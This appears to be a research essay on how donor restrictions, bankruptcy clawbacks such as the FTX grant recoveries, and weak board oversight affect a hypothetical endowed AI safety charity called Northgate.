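It would be unclear whether the phrase covers much of Northgate's work. Researchers who study "AI control" design safeguards that should hold even if a model tries to get around them, and some would call this an alternative to alignment. Others test whether models could help someone make a biological weapon, which has little to do with a model's goals. Northgate's board would first decide whether each project qualifies. A court would get involved only if someone with standing objected, and few attorneys general employ anyone who could tell whether a project qualifies.

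The phrase would also allow some work the donor might regret funding. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published an influential method for training AI systems on people's judgments of their behavior. Many of its developers saw it as alignment research. AI companies later used it to turn language models into popular commercial products. People in the field still argue about whether it did more to make AI safe or to speed up AI development, and restricting the subject of research doesn't settle that kind of disagreement.

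If Northgate later wanted to spend the money differently, its chances would depend on the reason:

| What changes | What Northgate would ask for | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| The board decides that policy work would do more good | New purpose | Refusal, as in the Buck case, because the research is still possible |
| A law allows only government laboratories to do such research | New purpose | Approval, perhaps with the money going to another charity |
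| AI agents make the research so cheap that Northgate cannot use the income | New purpose, as wasteful | Uncertain |
| The donor required an office in one city, and the researchers have left it | New management term | Approval, unless the city was part of the purpose |
| The donor required Northgate to keep one company's shares | New investment term | Approval if the shares endanger the fund |

The situation in the first row is the most likely, and the law helps Northgate least there. People in AI safety change their minds about which research matters within a few years, so a perpetual fund could easily outlast the research agenda named in its title. The Barnes case took more than two years from petition to ruling, and the Robertson suit lasted more than six.

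If the donor is alive, Northgate can ask for consent to change the restriction and have an answer in a week. But this gives the donor back some of the influence that an irrevocable gift was supposed to remove, because a board that expects to need the donor's consent in two years has a reason not to annoy them. The donor still has less influence than a funder who can decline to renew a grant, since Northgate keeps the money either way. After the donor dies, the board would have to go to court, and in a state that follows the Smithers ruling, it might face a representative of the estate who knows the donor's views on AI only from old emails.

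If a gift were for Northgate's general purposes, the board could switch from alignment to policy immediately, and the donor would have no trust to enforce. But the board could also abandon technical work or fill the staff with friends, and nobody outside could do much about it as long as the board stayed within its charitable mission and followed the ordinary rules on conflicts of interest.

A donor can reduce the problem by restricting the gift's aim and leaving the method open. The gift could be for reducing the risk of serious harm from advanced AI, with a stated preference for alignment research that the board may set aside if it explains why in writing. The preference would carry moral weight but not be enforceable. Alternatively, the restriction could bind for ten years, when the donor's judgment is most likely to be up to date, and then lapse, which would spare Northgate a later dispute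 with the donor's heirs.

The donor could also name a different charity to receive the fund if Northgate breaks the terms. The judge in Musk's case described a California example from 2005, in which a donor had endowed a chair in heart and chest surgery at UCLA. If UCLA failed to meet the conditions, the money would go to another California medical school. This gives a competitor with relevant expertise a reason to watch Northgate. The tax deduction should also be safer, because the money never returns to the donor. But the competitor would have a financial interest in accusing Northgate, so the terms would need an independent way to decide whether Northgate had broken them.

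Some donors may care more about how Northgate behaves than what it studies. They could require it to remain a nonprofit, publish its results or refuse money from AI companies. Judges can apply such terms without knowing much about machine learning, but the terms can become outdated too. Musk's alleged conditions were of this kind, and one was that OpenAI's technology be open source. Many safety researchers now think that releasing the most capable models for anyone to download would be dangerous. If OpenAI had accepted that condition in a signed agreement in 2015, it might have needed a court's permission to withhold such models.

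## When a bankruptcy court can take a gift back

The donor of an irrevocable gift cannot demand it back, but the donor's creditors sometimes can. When a person or company goes bankrupt, a trustee gathers the debtor's property and divides it among the creditors. The trustee can also undo some payments the debtor made before the bankruptcy, including gifts to charity, which lawyers call a clawback.

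Historical notes in the U.S. Code trace the rule to an English statute of 1570. The rationale is that a donor who owes more than they own is giving away money that should go to their creditors. The gift may be final between the donor and the charity, but the creditors never agreed to it.

### Which gifts a trustee can undo

Section 548 of the Bankruptcy Code lets a trustee undo a "fraudulent transfer" that the debtor made in the two years before the bankruptcy filing. Actual fraud means the debtor intended to hinder, delay or cheat creditors. Debtors rarely admit this, so courts infer it from circumstances such as secrecy or payments to relatives. Constructive fraud does not require this intent. The trustee has to show that the debtor got less than "reasonably equivalent value" in return, and that it was insolvent (owing more than it owned) at the time or became insolvent because of the payment.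 Instead of insolvency, the trustee can show that the payment left a business with too little capital, or that the debtor expected to run up debts it could not pay.

A gift meets the first condition almost automatically, because the donor gets nothing in return of comparable value. The case then depends on the donor's finances on the day of the gift, which the charity usually knows little about.

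Section 544(b) gives the trustee a second way to take back a gift. The trustee may undo any transfer that an unsecured creditor could have undone under other law, according to FindLaw's *Trustee as lien creditor and as successor to certain creditors and purchasers*. That usually means state law, and most states allow about four years to challenge a transfer. Florida is one of them, according to *Section 548*, a glossary entry from the law firm Barnes Walker. Federal agencies that are owed money can have six or ten years, and courts disagree about whether a trustee may use those longer periods.

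Once a court undoes the transfer, the trustee still has to recover the money under section 550, also reproduced on FindLaw, which allows recovery of the property or, if the court orders it, its value. The trustee can recover from the first recipient or any later one, but only once in total. Later recipients are protected if they gave value, acted in good faith and did not know that the transfer could be undone. If Northgate has spent a gift on salaries, its researchers keep their pay and the trustee claims the full amount from Northgate.

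Section 546 sets a separate deadline for the trustee to sue, generally two years from the start of the bankruptcy case and sometimes a year longer. A charity could therefore be sued over a gift more than five years after receiving it, if the gift arrived three and a half years before the bankruptcy.

### Why charities have little defense

Section 548 gives a defense to recipients who took a payment in good faith, letting them keep it "to the extent" that they gave the debtor value in exchange. A landlord who received $50,000 in rent from an insolvent company for office space worth $50,000 can normally keep the money. A charity that received $50,000 may have given the public a great deal, but it gave the debtor nothing that creditors could share, so its good faith does not protect any of the money.

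In the 1990s trustees used these rules to seek the return of tithes that church members had paid while insolvent. Congress responded with the *Religious Liberty and Charitable Donation Protection Act of 1998*, which created a safe harbor for charitable gifts. A trustee cannot treat a gift as constructive fraud if it was no more than 15 percent of the donor's gross income for that year, or if it was larger but consistent with the donor's usual giving. The protection also covers state-law claims that a trustee brings under section 544(b).

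The safe harbor has gaps that matter for AI safety organizations. It covers only gifts from a "natural person", so a gift from a company or a company's foundation gets no protection. It also applies only to constructive fraud, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute, a professional association, so a charity can lose even a modest gift from an individual who was trying to cheat creditors.

The third gap is that the safe harbor covers only gifts of cash or a "financial instrument". The Institute gives real estate as an example of a gift that does not qualify. The tax code's definition of a financial instrument lists shares, debts, options and similar contracts but does not mention cryptocurrencies. A charity that received tokens like Vitalik Buterin's SHIB could not be sure the safe harbor applied, even though an individual gave them.

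In a case about a couple who had given their church more than 15 percent of their income, a Tenth Circuit Bankruptcy Appellate Panel (2012) let the trustee recover only the excess. The Tenth Circuit (2013), a federal appeals court, held that the trustee could recover the whole contribution. Under that reading, a donor with an income of $10 million can safely give $1.5 million, but a gift of $1.6 million puts all $1.6 million at risk.

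### A grant that is half spent

Suppose Northgate received $6 million from Calder, a cryptocurrency company, on March 1, 2025. Calder filed for bankruptcy 20 months later, on November 1, 2026. By then Northgate had spent $3 million on the research Calder wanted to support.

The two-year period under section 548 reaches back to November 1, 2024, so it covers the grant. The trustee's accountants conclude that Calder was already insolvent in March 2025. Calder received nothing in return, so the grant was constructive fraud even if Calder's managers wanted to make AI safer and thought the company was healthy. The safe harbor does not apply because Calder is a company.

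The trustee can demand all $6 million. Northgate has $3 million of the grant left and would have to pay the other $3 million from unrestricted funds, because it cannot use gifts that other donors restricted to particular projects. The trustee has until at least November 1, 2028, to sue, so Northgate could spend another two years not knowing whether it owes the money.

Small changes to the facts would change the result:

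| Change | Can the trustee recover the money? |
|---|---|
| Calder was solvent, had enough capital and was not trying to cheat anyone | No |
| The grant arrived 30 months before the bankruptcy | Not under section 548, but probably under state law |
| Calder's founder gave $6 million in cash from a year's income of $50 million | No, unless the founder meant to cheat creditors |
| The founder's income that year was only $30 million | Yes, if the founder was insolvent and had no history of giving on that scale |
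| Calder paid a fair price for Northgate to test its software | No, if Northgate acted in good faith |

In the last case, Northgate is a contractor rather than a grantee. It keeps the money, but it now has a customer whose products it is supposed to judge.

### How FTX's gifts reached AI safety groups

FTX was one of the largest cryptocurrency exchanges until it filed for bankruptcy on November 11, 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had taken customers' money to cover risky bets by his trading firm, Alameda Research, and was later sentenced to 25 years in prison. He was also a major donor to work on AI risk. The FTX Future Fund launched in February 2022 and planned to give away between $100 million and $1 billion in its first year. It had awarded $160 million by September 1, according to Fortune (2022). When the total was $132 million, about $20 million of it had gone to 76 grants and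 investments in AI.

After the collapse, some recipients never received money that the fund had promised. Fortune reported that the Future Fund's staff resigned the day before the bankruptcy and wrote that the fund would be unable to honor "many committed grants." Other recipients had already been paid and learned that they might have to give the money back. A grantee halfway through a multi-year grant could face both problems.

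FTX's new managers, who had the powers of a trustee, then began trying to recover gifts. The safe harbor did not protect the recipients, because the donors were companies and their founder had committed fraud. Timing did not protect them either, because most of the money had gone out within a year of the bankruptcy.

Effective Ventures, a pair of British and American charities, then housed the Centre for Effective Altruism, the careers service 80,000 Hours and other projects. It paid FTX's bankruptcy estate $26,786,503, equal to everything the two charities had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. The American charity paid about $22.5 million of this, and the estate let it keep about $2.7 million it had received in 2018 and 2019.

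A commenter replying to Habryka, the head of Lightcone Infrastructure, suggested this was because the 2018 gifts were more than four years old at the time of the bankruptcy, and it would have been harder to show that Alameda was already insolvent when they were made. The commenter also noted that FTX's lawyers had told the court it would not be worth suing many of the small groups that had received money through Effective Ventures.

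Effective Ventures said that ordinary donations would not pay for the settlement, because the money had either come from FTX or been set aside with its original donor's support. A law firm it hired found no evidence that anyone at the organization had known of the fraud. Effective Ventures announced at the same time that it would spin off its projects as independent organizations, partly because the past year's events had shown the drawbacks of keeping them together.

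The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety nonprofit, received $1.25 million in FTX funding in 2022. In its statement *Funding from FTX* (2022), ARC concluded that the money belonged "morally (if not legally)" to FTX's customers or creditors, and it set the money aside. ARC noted that it had not spent most of the money and had other supporters willing to fill the gap, and that the moral question was harder for groups without those advantages. In 2024 it returned the grant, less its legal and administrative costs.

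Lightcone had neither advantage. It had received about $4 million between March and October 2022, and Habryka wrote that it had spent almost all of it by the time FTX collapsed. He offered the estate about $700,000, out of roughly $900,000 in assets and cash. The estate rejected the offer and sued for $5 million, including a $1 million escrow deposit that FTX had put up for Lightcone and that Habryka said was still with the escrow company. The suit also named the Center for Applied Rationality, the charity that had given Lightcone its legal status by acting as its fiscal sponsor.

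Lightcone paid $1.7 million, according to *The Lightcone is nothing without its people*, plus legal fees equal to about 15 percent of what FTX had given it. The total was around $2.3 million, well over half of the grants. The settlement was less than the full claim but more than twice the first offer. Habryka had followed lawyers' advice not to answer some of the estate's early messages, which he later thought was a mistake. He spent most of a year's energy on the case.

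The settlement also made Lightcone more dependent on one donor. Open Philanthropy had declined to fund the repayment to FTX, so Jaan Tallinn and an affiliated organization provided the $1.7 million as an advance on future gifts. Tallinn expects to pay only half of what his grant evaluators recommend for Lightcone until he has withheld $1.29 million, so the settlement will affect its budget for years.

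Other cases ended in full repayment. BERI, a charity that supports university research on existential risk, announced that it had returned all its FTX funds after settlement talks. Stanford University agreed to return more than $5.5 million in gifts, largely for pandemic research, according to Blockworks' *Stanford University to return FTX donations worth $5.5M*. The estate also investigated the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit that FTX had given at least $6.5 million in 2022. In October 2023 the estate asked the court for a subpoena to obtain payment records and contracts, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023). The estate did not accuse the Center of wrongdoing in that request.

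In a much smaller case, the blog Aceso Under Glass describes a writer who had received $33,000 and still had about $6,000 of it. Any legal duty to repay had expired in 2024, two years after the bankruptcy, but the writer decided that keeping stolen money was wrong and that it should go to the victims or another cause.

The moral case for repayment became less simple as FTX's estate recovered. In October 2024 a judge approved a plan to repay customers, helped by the sale of FTX's stake in the AI company Anthropic. The 98 percent of customers who had held $50,000 or less would be paid within 60 days of the plan taking effect, according to Claims Journal's *FTX Cleared to Repay Billions in Settlements After Bankruptcy Plan OK* (2024). Even shareholders, who normally get nothing in a bankruptcy, could receive up to $230 million, more than eight times what Effective Ventures had paid. But the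 estate valued customers' accounts at November 2022 prices, so people who had held bitcoin missed a large rise. When the charities were deciding what to do in 2022 and 2023, nobody could be sure that customers would get most of their money back.

### Madoff, Petters and Minnesota's law

Two earlier frauds show that a court's power to take money back from a charity depends heavily on what the charity gave in return. Bernard Madoff's investment firm, which collapsed in December 2008, paid its clients invented profits out of other clients' deposits. Many charities had invested with Madoff and lost heavily, but some had withdrawn more than they put in. Hadassah, an American Jewish women's organization, had deposited about $40 million and withdrawn about $130 million. In 2010 it agreed to pay Madoff's trustee $45 million, roughly half the difference.

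Hadassah was an investor, so its deposits counted as value given to Madoff's firm, and the dispute concerned only the amount it withdrew beyond those deposits. A charity that had received a $130 million donation would have given no value, and the trustee could have claimed all of it.

The case of Tom Petters, a Minnesota businessman convicted in 2009 of running a fraud worth more than $3 billion, was closer to FTX's. Petters was a prominent donor to colleges and other charities, and the official in charge of recovering money for his victims tried to reclaim gifts that some of these institutions had received years earlier. Minnesota allowed six years for such claims, longer than most states, and in fraud cases that period might not start until someone discovered the fraud.

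Since 2012, Minnesota's fraudulent-transfer statute has generally excluded gifts made to charities more than two years before the suit. This removes most of the extra time that section 544(b) would otherwise give a trustee relying on Minnesota law, and it lets a charity treat a gift as final much sooner. It cannot block a claim under section 548, because a state cannot change federal bankruptcy law. Similar laws in every state would not have protected Lightcone, because its grants all arrived within about eight months of FTX's bankruptcy.

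Habryka thinks bankruptcy law treats nonprofits badly and would extend the 1998 safe harbor to companies and foundations. A commenter replied that a company that knew it was failing could then give large sums to causes its managers liked instead of paying its debts. It would also be hard to choose a limit. Fifteen percent of gross income might be reasonable for an individual, but a grocery chain has high revenue and thin profits, so 15 percent of its revenue could exceed its profit. A limit based on profits would not have protected FTX's grantees, because FTX reported large losses on its taxes.

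The commenter suggested making protection for large corporate gifts depend on whether the company had a thorough audit. That seems the more promising reform, because a charity can ask for an audit. But advocates of any reform have to answer the objection that customers would be paying for research they did not choose to fund.

### What a recipient can do

Northgate should first find out who is paying, because the name on the grant letter may not be the name on the bank transfer. The escrow deposit for Lightcone seems to have come from North Dimension, a company that Alameda had used to take in FTX customers' deposits. A charity can ask which entity is sending the money, where that entity got it, and whether it has audited accounts.

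Asking these questions would not have exposed the fraud at FTX, since professional investors who examined the company also missed it. But recipients would have learned that the donor was a young company rather than a person, which is enough to rule out the safe harbor. Effective Ventures made its donor checks more rigorous in the year after FTX collapsed.

Gifts from an individual's own wealth are safer, particularly in cash or shares, but the safe harbor suits endowments poorly because it depends on income, and most founders' wealth consists of shares they have not sold. To give Northgate $200 million within the 15 percent limit, a donor would need a gross income of more than $1.3 billion that year. Spreading the gift over ten years would lower the required income to about $133 million a year, but Northgate would again depend on someone who could stop paying. The donor's solvency is better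 protection for a gift on that scale, since a billionaire with few debts who gives away a tenth of their fortune still has plenty left for creditors.

Money that the donor gave away long ago is safer still. If a donor contributed to a donor-advised fund or private foundation in 2016, and that fund or foundation makes a grant to Northgate in 2026, a trustee would generally have to undo the 2016 contribution to recover the money. This helps only if the foundation already holds the money. The Future Fund was passing on money that FTX's companies had only recently supplied.

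Northgate should also sell donated tokens as soon as it receives them. Besides avoiding the usual price risk of a volatile asset, this would leave it with roughly as much cash as a court might order it to repay. A court can order a charity to repay a gift's value instead of returning the gift itself, and it may use the value on the day of the gift. If Northgate accepted $10 million in tokens and held them while they fell to $2 million, it could owe $10 million and have only $2 million. This is most likely to happen when the donor issued the tokens, because a token's price usually falls when the company behind it collapses.

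The last protection is a reserve. Holding the entire gift for four years would be safest, but a research group has little use for money it can't spend for that long. Northgate can get part of the benefit by spending its older money first. If it has $10 million in the bank when Calder's $6 million arrives, and other grants cover half of its $10 million annual budget, its old money can cover the rest for two years without any cut in spending. By the time it starts on Calder's money, the section 548 period has passed and only state-law claims remain.

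An endowed organization already works like this, since it spends only a small part of its capital each year. If a donor gave Northgate $200 million and went bankrupt 20 months later, Northgate would have spent about $17 million, and ordinary investment returns might have replaced that amount. Northgate could return the full gift to the creditors, which Lightcone could not, but it would then have no endowment. FTX's estate thought many small grantees were not worth suing, but a charity holding $200 million would be one of the first recipients a trustee pursued.

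## Who holds an endowed board to account

A bankruptcy trustee can take money from an endowed charity only if the donor goes bankrupt. If Northgate's donor stays solvent and its board follows the gift letter, the remaining outsiders have much less power over Northgate. Many nonprofit boards are also self-perpetuating, meaning that members choose their own successors. Such a board does not need outside money or votes if its fund is large enough. The Future of Life Institute and the Lightcone Foundation, which share directors, are close to that position.

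An ordinary charity has to keep several groups of people reasonably satisfied. This is what happens to their influence when a fund covers the whole budget:

| Who | What they can do to an ordinary charity | What they can do to a fully endowed one |
|---|---|---|
| Donors | Stop giving | Complain, or sue if the gift's terms and state law allow it |
| Customers | Go elsewhere | Go elsewhere, at little cost to the charity |
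| Members | Vote out the board | Nothing, if the board elects itself |
| Attorney general and IRS | Sue, or revoke the tax exemption | The same |
| Press | Alert regulators and put off donors | Alert regulators |
| Staff | Resign | Resign, though the charity can afford to replace them |

Regulators can still act against an endowed board, but they mostly do so over theft, self-dealing and broken gift terms. If Northgate's board spent $10 million a year on careful research that the rest of the field considered useless, it would not be breaking the law.

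The press matters most when someone else can act on what it reports. *The Role of Nonprofit Endowments* (Fisman and Hubbard, 2003) describes the Bishop Estate, a charitable trust that a member of Hawaii's royal family created in 1884. By 1997 it held $10 billion, and its five trustees used the money for political donations and for investments in companies they owned. A journalist exposed them, and they lost their posts in 1999, after the IRS threatened the trust's tax exemption.

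Bad publicity discourages unwise but legal conduct mainly by putting off donors. *The Quick (Spending) and the Dead* (Galle 2021) summarizes an earlier study by Galle and David Walker of university presidents named on a published list of the ten best paid. Donations to their universities fell afterwards, and the presidents' pay grew more slowly. A university that needed no donations would have had less reason to react.

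### Why nobody owns a charity

A company's shareholders are its "residual claimants", who own whatever is left after everyone else has been paid. If managers waste $1 million, the shareholders lose it, so they have a reason to watch. They can vote out the directors or sell to a buyer who will replace them. A charity may not distribute its profits to the people who control it, so it has no shareholders.

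The economists Eugene Fama and Michael Jensen argued in 1983 that having no shareholders is what makes large donations to charities possible. If a charity had shareholders, a donor who gave $100 to feed the hungry would have to worry that it would end up as a dividend. But without shareholders, nobody loses personally when managers waste money. Fama and Jensen proposed separating the people who propose and carry out decisions from the people who approve and monitor them, and putting large donors among the monitors. Someone who gives their own money every year has a reason to check what last year's gift achieved. They also thought charities could write employment contracts that attract people who care more about the mission than the pay, and they concluded that waste by managers was a fairly small problem.

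Their argument works less well for an endowed charity. A donor who has given Northgate $200 million irrevocably can still join the board and take an interest, but can no longer withhold the money. When that donor leaves the board, the other members pick the replacement. Glaeser's *The Governance of Not-For-Profit Firms* (2002) argues more generally that the only check on a nonprofit's managers is a board that rarely answers to anyone outside.

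Economists call the gap between what funders want and what managers do with their money an "agency cost". Investors in young companies limit it by paying in stages, so that founders have to show results before each new round. Yearly grants work similarly, but an endowment provides all the money at the start. Unlike a company, which can return excess cash to shareholders, a charity has no practical way to give money back.

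This theory is awkward to apply to a safety organization because it counts any departure from the donor's wishes as a loss, while permanent capital is meant to let the organization ignore funders when they are wrong. If Northgate publishes a finding that embarrasses its donor, the gap between donor and manager has widened, but the endowment is working as intended. The theory is more useful when managers depart from the donor's wishes for their own benefit, through high pay, easy work or a reluctance to admit that a project has failed.

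### Smith, Turgot, Mill and Posner

Adam Smith described this last kind of departure in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776). He thought people work about as hard as they need to, and that an endowed salary reduces the need. At Oxford, he wrote, most of the professors had "given up altogether even the pretence of teaching". He also blamed the colleges' self-government, because when teachers supervise one another, each lets the others neglect their duties if they let him neglect his own.

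Smith did not think outside supervision was a good substitute. A bishop or a government minister could force a professor to lecture, but would probably know little about the subject and might use the power capriciously. AI safety has the same difficulty, because the people best able to judge Northgate's research are mostly colleagues, former colleagues or competitors.

Turgot, later France's finance minister, attacked perpetual foundations in a 1757 article for the *Encyclopédie*. His main objection was that founders cannot pass on their enthusiasm, so although the first managers may share it, later ones only follow a routine. Needs also change while a foundation's rules stay the same, so a useful foundation can become useless or harmful. He pointed out that if everyone who ever lived had kept a tomb, farmers would have had to knock some down to find land to plough. He preferred associations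 funded by their members' contributions because these would end when people stopped believing in them, an argument close to the modern case for renewable grants.

John Stuart Mill agreed that the dead should not control property forever. In essays of 1833 and 1869, he argued that the state should respect a founder's instructions for as long as the founder could reasonably have foreseen the circumstances, and then be free to redirect the money. But he also opposed abolishing endowments. Markets supply what most customers already want and governments supply what most voters want, so an endowment may be the only way to pay for something valuable that few people yet appreciate.

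Richard Posner, a former federal judge who helped found the economic analysis of law, goes furthest among modern critics. He called a perpetual foundation "a completely irresponsible institution, answerable to nobody", compared it to a hereditary monarch, and said it faces no political controls. He admitted that economists then have to explain why such foundations are not total scandals.

### Do rich charities waste more?

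The best-known attempt to measure the problem is *Agency Problems of Excess Endowment Holdings in Not-for-Profit Firms* by Core, Guay and Verdi (2006). They used tax returns from 8,727 American nonprofits between 1992 and 2001, leaving out grantmaking foundations. A large endowment can be reasonable, since a theater with erratic ticket sales needs more savings than a hospital with steady fees. So they predicted how many years of spending each organization would hold, based on its size, how much its revenue fluctuated, whether it could borrow, and its state and industry. They called anything above the prediction an "excess endowment", then compared the quarter of organizations with the largest excess to the rest.

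The share of spending that went to programs, as opposed to fundraising and administration, was 1.77 percentage points lower in the top quarter. On Northgate's budget that would be $177,000 a year. Chief executives in the top quarter earned about 8 percent more. The excess did not seem to be savings for a planned expansion, because 62 percent of the organizations that entered the top quarter were still there five years later, and those that kept a large excess did not go on to expand their programs much faster. The links with pay and program spending appeared stronger when the researchers counted only money free of donor restrictions.

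These differences are moderate and may not be real. Calabrese and Gupta (2019), in *A Replication of "Agency Problems of Excess Endowment Holdings in Not-for-profit Firms"*, reproduced the finding on pay using the original method. When they changed the statistical model to fit the theory better, excess endowments were associated with lower pay and a higher share of spending on programs. The result is weak evidence for either side because a defensible change to the model reversed it.

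Even if the original figures are right, the endowments may not have caused the differences. A director who is good at raising money may earn more and also build a larger endowment. The cost of investing a large fund counts as administration. A well-known organization may attract both big gifts and expensive staff. The share of spending that goes to programs also does not measure their quality. A safety organization that spent 95 percent of its budget on worthless research would score better on this measure than one that spent 80 percent on research that changed how companies test their models.

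The studies also cover few organizations like a fully endowed Northgate, whose fund would equal 20 to 25 years of spending, so there is little data on how savings of that size affect managers. Arts organizations were the best-endowed of the main groups that Core and colleagues studied, yet half of them held less than 1.34 years of spending. Fisman and Hubbard measured endowments a little differently, and in their sample a science research organization needed only about eight years' worth to be in the top tenth of its field.

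A newer, much larger study gives a more favorable picture of endowed charities. In *The Risk, Reward, and Asset Allocation of Nonprofit Endowment Funds*, Lo, Matveyev and Zeume (2025) collected the tax filings of 374,351 American nonprofits from 2008 to 2020, of which about 40,000 had endowments. Those with endowments increased their charitable spending faster than others of similar size. This doesn't show that the endowments helped, because donors may prefer to endow organizations that are already growing.

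Lo and colleagues also found that the endowments earned an average of 4.3 percent a year after fees, while a conservative mix of investments earned 6.7 percent. Smaller funds did worse than larger ones, and organizations with fewer independent directors tended to get lower returns. A fund that earns 4.3 percent and pays out 4.5 percent shrinks even before inflation. Shareholders might well replace the managers of a company that lagged this far behind for twelve years, but a charity's beneficiaries have no such power and may never notice.

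*Do operating reserves stabilize spending by nonprofit organizations?* followed nonprofits from 1995 to 2011 and found no link between ordinary reserves and agency problems. Reserves helped organizations keep up spending in bad years, but only slightly. Holding several months' spending in the bank would probably not create agency problems at Northgate, though the finding may not apply to much larger funds.

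A study whose abstract was posted on LexBlog found no evidence that quasi-endowments, which a board might set up to discipline itself, ease the conflicts over program spending or executive pay that come with unrestricted wealth. This is unsurprising, because the board can undo the arrangement.

### What happens when oversight changes

Fisman and Hubbard's study of oversight starts from the premise that savings let a charity keep working through a bad year, but managers can divert savings more easily than money they have to spend at once. Donors who trust the oversight should therefore be willing to let a charity save more.

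Fisman and Hubbard (2005), in *Precautionary savings and the governance of nonprofit organizations*, followed nonprofits in different American states over time. Where oversight was weak, managers' pay tracked donations more closely, and charities put a smaller share of donations into their endowments. One would expect the first result if managers were taking a cut of the gifts, and the second if donors knew they were.

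Their 2003 study of 4,546 nonprofits gave mixed results. They scored each state from 0 to 8 by counting the attorney general's legal powers over charities, such as the power to issue subpoenas or require regular reports. The score was unrelated to endowment size. After adjusting for industry, size and local income, they found that charities in stricter states got more of their revenue from donations, by about 0.4 percentage points for each extra power. The difference between the most lenient and strictest states would be about 3 points, compared with the 14 percent of revenue that the average charity got from donations. However, states differ in many other ways, and some may have passed strict laws because they had more scandals.

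Desai and Yetman found in *Constraining Managers without Owners* that charities in states with stronger rules for detecting misconduct spent more on their work and paid insiders less.

Changes in the law allow better comparisons because the same organizations appear before and after. *Regulating CEO pay* (Babenko, 2021) used data on 14,765 nonprofits from 2009 to 2017 and found that chief executives' pay fell by 2 to 3 percent after New York passed a law reducing their influence over it. Donations, revenue and the number of volunteers rose. Some executives had probably been paid slightly more than was needed to keep them, and the cut did no visible harm. In earlier work, Galle found that overhead and executive pay at private foundations fell by 5 to 10 percent after states gave donors the right to sue, though he warns that the same legislation often changed other rules.

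Galle's 2021 study comes closest to showing how foundations behave without supervision. He matched foundations' tax returns to a directory that lists their donors and whether each is alive. Donors die at fairly random times, so a sudden change after a death is more likely to come from the loss of the donor than from the foundation's age. He found that when the last living donor died, overhead rose by 10 to 12 percent and the share of assets the foundation spent each year fell by about 7 percent, toward the legal minimum of 5 percent. He concludes that unsupervised managers run foundations partly for their own comfort and security.

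Part of this may have other explanations. Many donors leave their foundation a large bequest, which would lower the share it spends until its grants catch up, and the staff may have to take over work the donor did for free. The donors in the study also often ran their foundations, whereas Northgate's donor might never have attended a meeting. But Galle's finding suggests that a living donor can restrain managers even without a contract to enforce, and that this restraint ends when the donor dies.

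### The Hershey Trust

The largest American test of who can overrule an endowed board involves the trust that funds the Milton Hershey School. Hershey and his wife founded it as a school for orphans in Pennsylvania in 1909, and he later gave the school a controlling stake in the Hershey Company. The trustee is a separate company owned by the trust, so its directors in effect choose one another.

By 2002 more than half of the trust's money was in Hershey shares. The directors decided to sell the company to diversify, as most investment advisers would have recommended. The share price jumped by about a quarter on the news. Workers, local residents and former pupils objected, fearing that a new owner would close factories in the town. The state attorney general, who was running for governor, persuaded a court to block the sale temporarily. In September the board voted down a $12.5 billion offer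 from the chewing gum company Wrigley and kept the shares.

The law professors Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff estimated in 2008 that blocking the sale cost Hershey's shareholders about $2.7 billion, including about $850 million for the trust. They argued that the official who was supposed to protect the schoolchildren protected voters' jobs at the children's expense. The shares later rose a lot, so the trust may not have lost by keeping them, but nobody blocked the sale for that reason.

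In 2016 the attorney general's office intervened again, accusing the directors of breaking a 2013 agreement on pay and conflicts of interest. They were earning six-figure sums for part-time work at a trust worth about $12 billion, which served about 2,000 pupils. In a settlement that July, the board agreed that several long-serving directors would leave and that directors would normally serve no more than ten years. The attorney general was then awaiting trial for perjury, and a jury convicted her a few weeks later.

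The 2016 intervention worked as oversight should, although it took a second agreement and years of press reports. In both cases, the state had the power to stop a very rich board. But the official who used that power in 2002 was running for election, and the board's decision was probably better for its beneficiaries. If Northgate criticized a company that employed 10,000 people in its home state, an elected official might scrutinize Northgate's management for political reasons.

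Most charities have the opposite problem of receiving no official scrutiny. Each attorney general's charity lawyers must cover hospitals, schools, religious groups and fraudulent fundraisers, and a state's formal powers are a poor guide to whether it will act. On the eight-point scale, which dates from the 1970s, California scored 8 and New York 7, but Pennsylvania and Hawaii scored 2 and Delaware scored 1. Yet the Hershey and Bishop cases took place in Pennsylvania and Hawaii, and Delaware was one of the two states that negotiated terms for OpenAI's restructuring. All three cases involved billions of dollars and a famous name. A safety organization with $200 million, honest accounts and a weak research program would probably not get the same attention.

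A diligent board could make up for some of this. The Cato Institute's *Control Without Ownership*, a study of nonprofit hospitals, reports that chief executives' pay and turnover responded to profits but that pay had no relationship with nonfinancial performance. Boards seem to monitor what they can easily measure, and a group that studies the risks of future AI systems has few numbers comparable to a hospital's counts of infections and deaths.

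### Reich's defense

Rob Reich, a political scientist at Stanford, accepts much of Posner's description. In *Just Giving* (2018) he argues that foundations answer to neither customers nor voters, and that tax breaks make the public pay for their donors' preferences. Galle calculates that an American who gives $10 million in appreciated shares to a new private foundation can save as much as $7.7 million in taxes.

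But Reich thinks this lack of accountability can be useful. A company will seldom pay for a project that might benefit other people in thirty years, and a politician who faces an election in two years has little reason to either. A foundation can try something that will probably fail. If it fails, the public has learned something at fairly low cost. If it works, the government can adopt it with the voters' approval, so on this view voters do have a say, but only after the experiment is over.

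This argument is strong for some kinds of safety research. Northgate could spend ten years on a method for detecting deception in AI systems, which no company wants to pay for because its competitors would benefit just as much. Other researchers could then test the method, and regulators could decide whether to require it. A long horizon is less useful to people who expect the next few years to be decisive, but they would still benefit from not having to please an AI company or an elected official.

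Reich's defense assumes that foundations take risks. Galle doubts that they do, because managers' reputations and jobs depend on avoiding embarrassing failures. He also points out that few managers try to fail in ways that would teach other people something. Nor does the defense justify perpetual foundations, which Reich himself has questioned. An experiment may need twenty years to produce a result, but it rarely needs two hundred.

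The defense is harder to extend to advocacy. Even strangers who dislike an organization can check its research results, but a campaign for a law produces nothing comparable to check, and it can succeed even if the idea behind it is wrong. A failed experiment mostly hurts the fund, whereas a bad law affects people who had no say in the campaign. American tax law makes a similar distinction. Charities may publish unlimited policy research, but private foundations face a heavy tax on lobbying, and public charities that choose the tax code's fixed limits can spend at most $1 million a year on it, however large they are.

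Supporters of endowed advocacy can reply that legislators still have to vote for the law and can be voted out. They can also point to the AI companies' lobbying budgets, which do not depend on public approval either. If nobody funds advocacy for people who would be harmed in twenty years, legislators will hear mainly from companies selling products now. Mill's argument for endowing unpopular ideas seems to cover this advocacy too.

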